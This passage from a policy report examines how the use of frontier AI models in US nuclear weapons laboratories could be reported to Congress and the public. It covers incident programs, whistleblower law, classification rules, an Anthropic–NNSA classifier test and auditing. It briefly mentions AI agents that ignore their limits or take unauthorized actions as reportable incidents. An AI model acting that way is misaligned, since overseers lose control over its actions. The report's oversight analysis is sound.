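- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm of this kind.

It defines a vulnerability as a weakness or systemic problem that could, among other things, materially affect a mission or lead to unintended behavior. If the program applied to Venado, a leak, an agent that ignored its limits and a flaw in OpenAI's software would all fit easily. The wrong softening temperature could count as a near miss if a reviewer caught it in time, and a tendency to confuse plastics could count as a vulnerability even before anyone relied on a wrong answer. DOE's occurrence criteria don't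 seem to have an equivalent.

Staff would have to report "promptly" to an official chosen by the Secretary of Defense, but the text sets no specific deadline. The official would decide whether each case needed a response across the department, within one program or at one location. A department-wide problem would require a written plan to correct it, and the department would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued using the system.

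Under the bill, the four defense committees would receive a summary every year from 2027 to 2031 with the number of reports, the main trends and any recommended changes. The summary would have to be unclassified, though it could have a classified annex. The bill wouldn't require the department to publish it.

The program applies to AI "within the Department of Defense," but NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy. A Los Alamos scientist who found an AI error in work on a warhead therefore could not use the program, even though an Air Force officer who found the same error in work on the missile could.

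Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also lists a pilot program on technology to show that a human authorized a consequential action. Such technology would also be useful to a laboratory that uses AI agents.

The fiscal 2027 NDAA, including section 1501, does not appear to have become law by early December, and the House may have changed the section before passing its bill. Negotiators could extend the program to NNSA by adding a few words, but they would have to decide whether laboratory contractors report to the Pentagon's official or to an NNSA official.

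### Whistleblowers

A scientist who thinks her laboratory is ignoring AI errors has some protection if she tells the right people. A provision of the fiscal 2000 NDAA lets DOE and contractor employees in defense work disclose even classified information to the department's inspector general, the FBI, or members and cleared staff of the congressional committees that mainly oversee the department. Employees must take proper steps to keep the information secure and must reasonably believe that it is direct evidence of wrongdoing, such as a broken law, gross mismanagement, a danger to public health or safety, or a false statement to Congress.

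One wrong answer from o3 is none of those things. The law is more useful against a cover-up than against ordinary carelessness. A manager who told scientists to stop logging errors might be guilty of gross mismanagement, and an official who knew of errors but told a committee there had been none would have made a false statement.

Whistleblower law doesn't protect someone who takes classified details to a reporter or a university computer scientist, and disclosing Restricted Data to them can be a crime. Even a lawful complaint carries some risk for a person whose job requires a clearance, because courts have been reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

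James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article in 2013 that argued for eliminating nuclear weapons. A laboratory reviewer had cleared it, but officials later decided that it contained classified information. The laboratory laid Doyle off in 2014, and said that the reason was a lack of funding, not his writing. A physicist at the laboratory who heard about the case might still hesitate to write even an unclassified article about o3's mistakes.

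Employees of AI companies have newer and narrower protection. California's law bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The law's exclusion for lawful federal activity limits how much it helps someone worried about weapons research. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a broader federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in 2025, but it does not appear to have become law.

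General federal law also protects employees of government contractors and subcontractors who report gross mismanagement or danger to the public. It would probably cover OpenAI's staff if NNSA signed an ordinary contract or if Triad bought the model under a subcontract. It is less certain to cover them under a partnership letter or an "other transaction" agreement. A cleared OpenAI researcher who wanted to report that the laboratories were ignoring a known fault might therefore need to find out what kind of agreement OpenAI had signed to know which law protected her.

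## Whether reporting can inform the public and protect nuclear secrets

A researcher might eventually learn what the model on Venado costs, but probably not how many people use it or how often its errors mislead them. NNSA could publish this information itself, but it would be hard to choose figures that are useful to citizens without revealing much new to a foreign weapons analyst.

### How a harmless number can give something away

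Suppose NNSA published a yearly count of the classified projects that use a frontier model, and the count rose from 14 to 15 just after one weapons program began. Neither fact is sensitive by itself, but a reader who put them together might infer that the new program uses AI.

NNSA could publish "10 to 24 projects" instead. The band would hide the step from 14 to 15, but it would also hide a rise from 10 to 24, which would more than double the laboratories' AI work. A change of band could also reveal the approximate total. If the published figure changed to "25 to 49", a reader who knew that projects usually start one at a time could guess that there were now about 25. NNSA could make such guesses harder by combining the figures for all three laboratories and publishing late. It might do better to publish the number of users instead of the number of projects. The number of users changes for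 so many ordinary reasons, such as hiring and training courses, that one new program would hardly show.

Under the Department of Energy's classification rule, the example of 14 and 15 projects would probably count as "association", in which unclassified facts combined in a specific way make a classified statement. The rule uses "compilation" more narrowly, for a large number of similar items whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds something secret. A trained classifier can classify a document by association, but if no classification guide covers a compilation of Restricted Data, the Director of DOE's Office of Classification decides. Officials also never mark such a compilation paragraph by paragraph, so an official who called a yearly AI report a classified compilation could withhold the whole page, including its harmless lines.

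Experts disagree about whether harmless items can add up to a secret. Quist (1991), a classification officer for a DOE contractor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that they can't. He reasoned that an adversary can collect unclassified items as easily as an official can, so if the collection reveals a secret, somebody should have classified one of the items. He cited a 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin about shipping and production records. Each record covered a trivial quantity, but enough of them together revealed an important total. The commission's answer was to protect enough of the individual records that nobody could work out the total.

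Choosing which items to protect is harder now that software can search thousands of public documents at once, but a committee can still use Quist's reasoning to question officials. If officials believe a page about AI would reveal a secret, they should be able to tell people with clearances what the secret is and which line on the page completes it. They could then remove that line and publish the rest.

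DOE already presumes by rule that the approximate power of a past US nuclear test is unclassified when stated as a range, such as "20-150 kilotons". It also presumes that the existence of weapon safety features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident, is unclassified. But it presumes that information about how materials behave inside a nuclear explosion is classified if it is useful mainly for weapons. By analogy, DOE could probably disclose that the laboratories tested a model before using it, but not the plutonium questions the model got wrong. No published ruling seems to apply these presumptions to AI.

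### Publishing totals

The size of the U.S. nuclear stockpile was secret for most of the Cold War. When the Obama administration disclosed in 2010 that the United States had 5,113 warheads, Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that his group's estimate had been off by only 87. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) put the total at 3,748 as of September 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *America's Nuclear Weapons Arsenal 2024* (2024) had estimated 3,708. Foreign intelligence services presumably had estimates at least as good, so they can't have learned much from the official totals.

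The public learned more from the number of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement than from the headline total, which outsiders had already estimated almost correctly. There were about 2,000 of these retired warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. The group had estimated 1,336, and it attributed the gap to the surprisingly low number of warheads dismantled in recent years, a slowdown that outsiders had missed.

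The government still withholds how many warheads of each type it has, but readers can sometimes infer a little about types from the totals. The stockpile grew by 20 warheads between September 2018 and September 2019. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* suggested that the increase might be the new low-yield W76-2, first produced in February 2019. This is the same kind of inference as in the example of 14 and 15 projects, but the government had already announced the W76-2, so readers learned at most roughly how many it had made. There is no public evidence that the disclosure did harm, though this is fairly weak reassurance because the government might keep such evidence secret.

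The government has also been inconsistent about publishing stockpile figures. The War Zone's *Newly Declassified Data Shows Unexplained Increase In U.S. Nuclear Warhead Stockpile* reports that it released none between September 2017 and October 2021. Rogoway (2024), in *Just How Many Nuclear Weapons Does The U.S. Actually Have?*, notes that three successive administrations differed over whether and when to publish. NNSA could just as easily stop publishing a voluntary AI report in a bad year.

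The intelligence agencies' surveillance statistics are more dependable, partly because Congress has required many of them by law since 2015. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has published them yearly since 2014. They include the number of foreigners whose communications the agencies target under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024. The agencies do not disclose who the targets are or how they choose them. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that the totals helped a target evade surveillance, and without them citizens would not know that the number of targets had more than tripled.

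The 2015 law also lets technology companies publish how many national security orders they receive, but only in bands, such as 0 to 499. For some kinds of order, they must wait at least six months. A company that received no orders therefore reports the same band as one that received 400. Twitter sued to publish exact numbers, and a federal appeals court ruled for the government in 2023. Reporting in bands is probably the best model for disclosing how many users a secret AI system has, although a wide band can be uninformative.

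### Publishing accidents and security violations

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's site reports describe individual events, so they show more about what went wrong than a total does. They usually give the building, the mistake and the response, and leave out classified details. In 2011, for example, technicians at Los Alamos put several plutonium rods close together to take a photograph, which risked starting a nuclear chain reaction. The Board's reports informed the public about this without revealing how to make a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon.

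These reports don't seem to have helped an adversary, but they have embarrassed NNSA. After journalists drew on them for a critical series in 2017, NNSA's Administrator reportedly urged the Board to restrict public access. The Board kept publishing, which it could do because it is a separate agency. An office inside NNSA probably could not have refused. But the Board deals with the safety of nuclear facilities, so it would have no obvious reason to report that a model had given a physicist a wrong figure for a warhead study.

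When DOE proposes to penalize a contractor for mishandling secrets, it publishes a notice that generally states which requirement the contractor broke, how serious the violation was and what penalty DOE proposes, but omits the secret itself. *Civil penalties*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows these penalties for violations of DOE's rules on Restricted Data and classification, and of other security requirements that a contract makes enforceable. One aim of the enforcement policy, as reproduced by FindLaw, is to find the root causes of security problems.

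If Triad broke an access rule and o3 showed one laboratory's weapon data to the wrong engineer as a result, the Department of Energy (DOE) could publish a notice of the violation without describing the weapon. DOE would have no violation to publish if o3 gave the engineer a wrong number. DOE's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties* (2005) limited the penalty system from the start to the protection of classified information. Everyone who commented on that rule represented a DOE contractor, so no outside group asked DOE to broaden it.

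The system may not last. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made the penalty rule expire after one year and the classification rule after five, unless the department extended them. The department withdrew it in July after adverse comments, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that a companion proposal could still have the same result.

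### Publishing a verdict without the evidence

The evidence of a model's accuracy on weapons problems is secret. The government has dealt with this kind of secrecy before by publishing experts' conclusions without their data. In 2006, JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances that has advised the government since 1960, reviewed the laboratories' research on aging plutonium. JASON concluded in an unclassified summary that most types of plutonium pit would last at least 100 years, but it did not identify the types that might not last that long. Members of Congress could use the conclusion in a public debate about whether the country needed new warheads.

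A later JASON study was less useful to outsiders. Its 2009 summary concluded that the laboratories could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades. The three laboratory directors, who could read the full classified report, told a member of Congress that the summary understated the difficulties. Readers without clearances could not check either view against the evidence. Publishing the summary was still better than publishing nothing, because the disagreement became public.

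NNSA has also helped a company publish test results. From April 2024, its experts tested whether the public could misuse Anthropic's Claude models to develop nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests took place in a top secret environment but did not examine whether Claude could help American weapons scientists. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA then drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones.

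NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy, so neither could show the other everything. They tested the classifier on invented conversations, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning examples and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Anthropic published these figures but not NNSA's list.

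A reader can estimate from the three percentages how many test examples were harmless, which Anthropic did not spell out. If the only errors were the 5.2 percent of concerning examples that the classifier missed, and errors made up 3.8 percent of the whole test, then about 73 percent of the examples were concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a test of 300, that leaves about 81 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms in 81 examples, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Anthropic also disclosed that the classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations, including discussions of news from the Middle East, and that a second step, which reviewed flagged conversations together, recognized them as harmless.

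The figures aren't enough to determine whether the classifier is useful. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI scientist with a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argued that the classifier is irrelevant if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets. No one can answer her fully without knowing what is on NNSA's list.

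The method could be adapted to o3. Weapons scientists could write unclassified questions that test the same skills as their secret work, such as telling two similar plastics apart, and NNSA could publish the score. Cleared overseers could receive a second score, based on secret questions. If the two scores differed widely, the overseers would know that the public one was a poor measure of o3's skill at the secret work, and NNSA could say so without revealing any secret questions.

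### What people have proposed

Nobody seems to have published a complete proposal for reporting on frontier models in nuclear weapons work, but several proposals cover part of the subject or could be extended to it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, recommended in 2021 that intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI assess the risks of AI systems that affect Americans. Deeks, the legal scholar who described the double black box, suggested in 2023 that Congress might regulate high-risk national security AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, which the President must approve in writing and report to the intelligence committees.

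| Proposal | What someone would report | Who would receive it | Would it cover NNSA's weapons work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-Valley CAREs' demands | Scope, funding, companies and links to weapons programs | The public | Only at Livermore |
| The commission's 2021 recommendation | Risks and effects on Americans | Mainly Congress and the public | No |
| Deeks's covert action model | High-risk uses and who approved them | Selected committees | Possibly, depending on the definition of high risk |
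| House bill on AI incidents | Numbers of incidents and faults, and trends | The four defense committees | No, only the Defense Department |
| Banks and Gillibrand's proposal | Suppliers' incidents and faults | The Defense Department | No |
| House bill on "other transactions" | Participants, purposes and amounts | The four defense committees | Yes, but only agreements that NNSA signs under that authority |
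| Rules ordered in the June 2026 memorandum | Unpublished | Unpublished | Probably, since they apply to national security systems |

Only Tri-Valley CAREs' demands would clearly give the public regular information about a weapons laboratory. The House's incident program would produce the most useful numbers if Congress extended it to NNSA.

### An illustrative annual report

A one-page public report could combine parts of these proposals. No agency or member of Congress has proposed the example below, and every entry in it is invented. It covers all three laboratories together for one year, and NNSA would publish it six months after the year ended.

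| Field | Invented entry | Use to a reader | Risk | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and model families | Supplier A, reasoning models; Supplier B, coding models (new this year) | Researchers know which public models to study | An adversary can study them too | Name the family, not the exact version or the date of an update |
| Broad purposes | Writing software; searching old reports; analyzing experiments; designing components | Shows whether use has spread from office work to design | A new purpose might point to a new warhead program | Choose from a fixed list, with no program names |
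| Users | 1,000 to 2,499 | Gives a scale for the number of incidents | A sudden rise might suggest an urgent problem | A wide band for all three laboratories |
| Excluded uses | Approving a design change, certifying a part, operating equipment | Gives auditors a promise to test | A very specific ban might reveal a weakness | State general rules and put exceptions in the annex |
| Tests before use | Both families passed; a second laboratory repeated the tests | Shows that someone other than the first testers checked | Scores by subject would show where a model fails | Pass or fail, against a threshold set beforehand |
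| Incidents by type and severity | Wrong result relied on: 25 to 99 minor, 0 to 9 serious. Information shown to the wrong person: 0 to 9. Unauthorized action: 0 to 9 | Shows what kind of failure is most common | A single case might be traceable to one project | Bands that start at zero, with details in the annex |
| Audits completed | One, with five recommendations, two still open | Shows whether anyone independent looked | An open recommendation might describe a weakness | Give numbers now and describe problems after someone fixes them |
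| Classified annex | 22 pages, sent to the four defense committees, the inspector general and GAO | Cleared readers know what to ask for | Very little | Give the length, date and recipients only |

Much of the information in the first two rows is already public. NNSA has named Amazon as the supplier of its classified cloud and has publicized AI's role in designing a test vehicle. The report would add a regular publication date and a place to record changes. In early 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that DOE was reviewing all of its contracts with the company and its uses of Anthropic's technology. A yearly list of suppliers would let the public see whether and how such a review affected the weapons laboratories.

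The incident row needs public definitions. A minor error might be one corrected before it affected a decision, and a serious error might be one that changed a judgment about a real part. The band "0 to 9" conceals a single incident, but it may hide too much when the incidents are serious, since a reader can't tell a year with no serious incidents from a year with nine. DOE already publishes notices about individual security violations, so NNSA could reasonably do the same for a serious AI error once the laboratories had fixed it.

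Combining the bands also gives readers only a rough error rate. Suppose there were 54 minor wrong results and 1,800 users, or 30 wrong results per 1,000 users. From the bands in the table, a reader could tell only that the rate was between 10 and 99 per 1,000. NNSA could solve this by publishing the rate. "About 30 per 1,000 users" would be more informative than both bands without revealing the number of users or errors, and a rise to 60 the following year would be obvious. Rates are less safe when the numbers are small, because a rate based on one or two events can be traced back to them.

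The annex fits DOE's existing practice. Under the department's classification rule, officials are already supposed to put Restricted Data in a separate classified addendum when it is important to give the public as much information as possible. NNSA's stockpile plan uses the same arrangement.

### How the report could go wrong

The surveillance statistics include a good example of a misleading number. In 2022 the government reported that the FBI had made up to 3.4 million searches for information about Americans in data collected under Section 702 in a single year, well over twice as many as the year before. The same report explained that about 1.9 million of these searches came from one investigation into foreign hackers attacking critical infrastructure. Many readers still took the total as evidence of mass snooping, but the explanation allowed a careful reader to discount it.

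An AI report would have the same problem in its first years. If the laboratories made it easier to log errors, the total would rise even if the model had become more accurate. NNSA should state when the logging method changed and, if possible, publish one year's figures under both methods. Some people would still quote the larger number without the explanation. That is a drawback, but the official success stories the public already gets can mislead in the opposite direction.

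Officials might also classify information because it embarrasses them. DOE's rule forbids them to classify nuclear information to hide administrative error, inefficiency or violations of law, or to prevent embarrassment. It also forbids the Director of the Office of Classification to classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need. But outsiders have little power to enforce these prohibitions. Someone who requests a declassification review of an ordinary national security secret can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, but if the secret is Restricted Data, the final appeal goes to a DOE official.

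The rule encourages people with clearances to challenge a classification they think is wrong, requires an initial answer within 60 days and forbids retaliation. A fixed report format would help people without clearances. If one year's report gave the rate of wrong results and the next year's left it out, any reader would notice, and a committee could ask why. Requiring the fields by law would make them even harder to leave out.

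Three people could probably compile the page in a few weeks if the records existed, but creating the records would take much longer. If 1,800 scientists each spent five minutes a week logging errors, they would use 150 hours a week, about as much as almost four full-time employees work. NNSA could reduce this by asking scientists to log only errors that somebody relied on, and by checking a random sample of the rest. The laboratories would need some such record anyway to find out which tasks the model does badly, so it wouldn't be fair to attribute all of this time to public reporting.

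### Who could check a published total

Readers would have to trust the page unless someone independent could compare it with the laboratories' records. The search totals in the surveillance statistics, for example, were incomplete because an FBI tool had let staff run searches that the bureau was not counting. Justice Department lawyers learned of the uncounted searches in 2024, but no outsider could have discovered them.

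The inspector general could start soonest, without waiting for a request from Congress. Its auditors could recount users from the access logs in a few days. The 2010 Reducing Over-Classification Act, discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, required inspectors general to evaluate their own departments' classification practices, so the auditors also have some experience of judging secrecy. But the office has an acting head and a shrinking budget, and it would struggle to judge whether o3's answer about a plastic was wrong.

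The Secretary of Energy has less influence over GAO, so its confirmation of a total would be more convincing. GAO would also be well suited to comparing several years of reports and asking why a field had changed. However, it is slower to start and has the same shortage of weapons physicists.

An independent panel with clearances could supply the missing knowledge. Its members might be retired weapons designers, university physicists and computer scientists who study how language models fail. They could decide whether an error was minor or serious, since the laboratories have an obvious interest in that decision. JASON is the natural example, but such a panel has no legal right to records and depends on its sponsor. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its long-standing contract with JASON, and NNSA stepped in to keep the group working. If NNSA also paid for the panel that checked its AI figures, it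 could choose the questions and decline to renew the contract after an unwelcome answer. Congress could avoid some of these problems by giving the panel its own budget, fixed terms for members and a right to see the logs. It would still have trouble finding members who had never worked for a weapons laboratory or an AI company.

The inspector general's auditors could obtain the records, and a panel could check the physics. Together they could estimate how many errors the laboratories had missed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the auditors drew a random sample of 300 answers on which scientists had relied. The laboratories had logged 12 errors in that sample. The panel, without seeing the log, found 15 errors, including six of those 12. The panel had caught half of the logged errors. If it had also caught half of all the errors, the sample would contain about 30, of which the laboratories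 had logged 40 percent.

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. It works only if the two searches are independent and every error is about equally easy to find. The panel might miss the same subtle errors as the physicist who asked the question, so the true number would probably be higher than 30. NNSA could print the result beside its own total and note that the laboratories had probably logged at most 40 percent of the errors.
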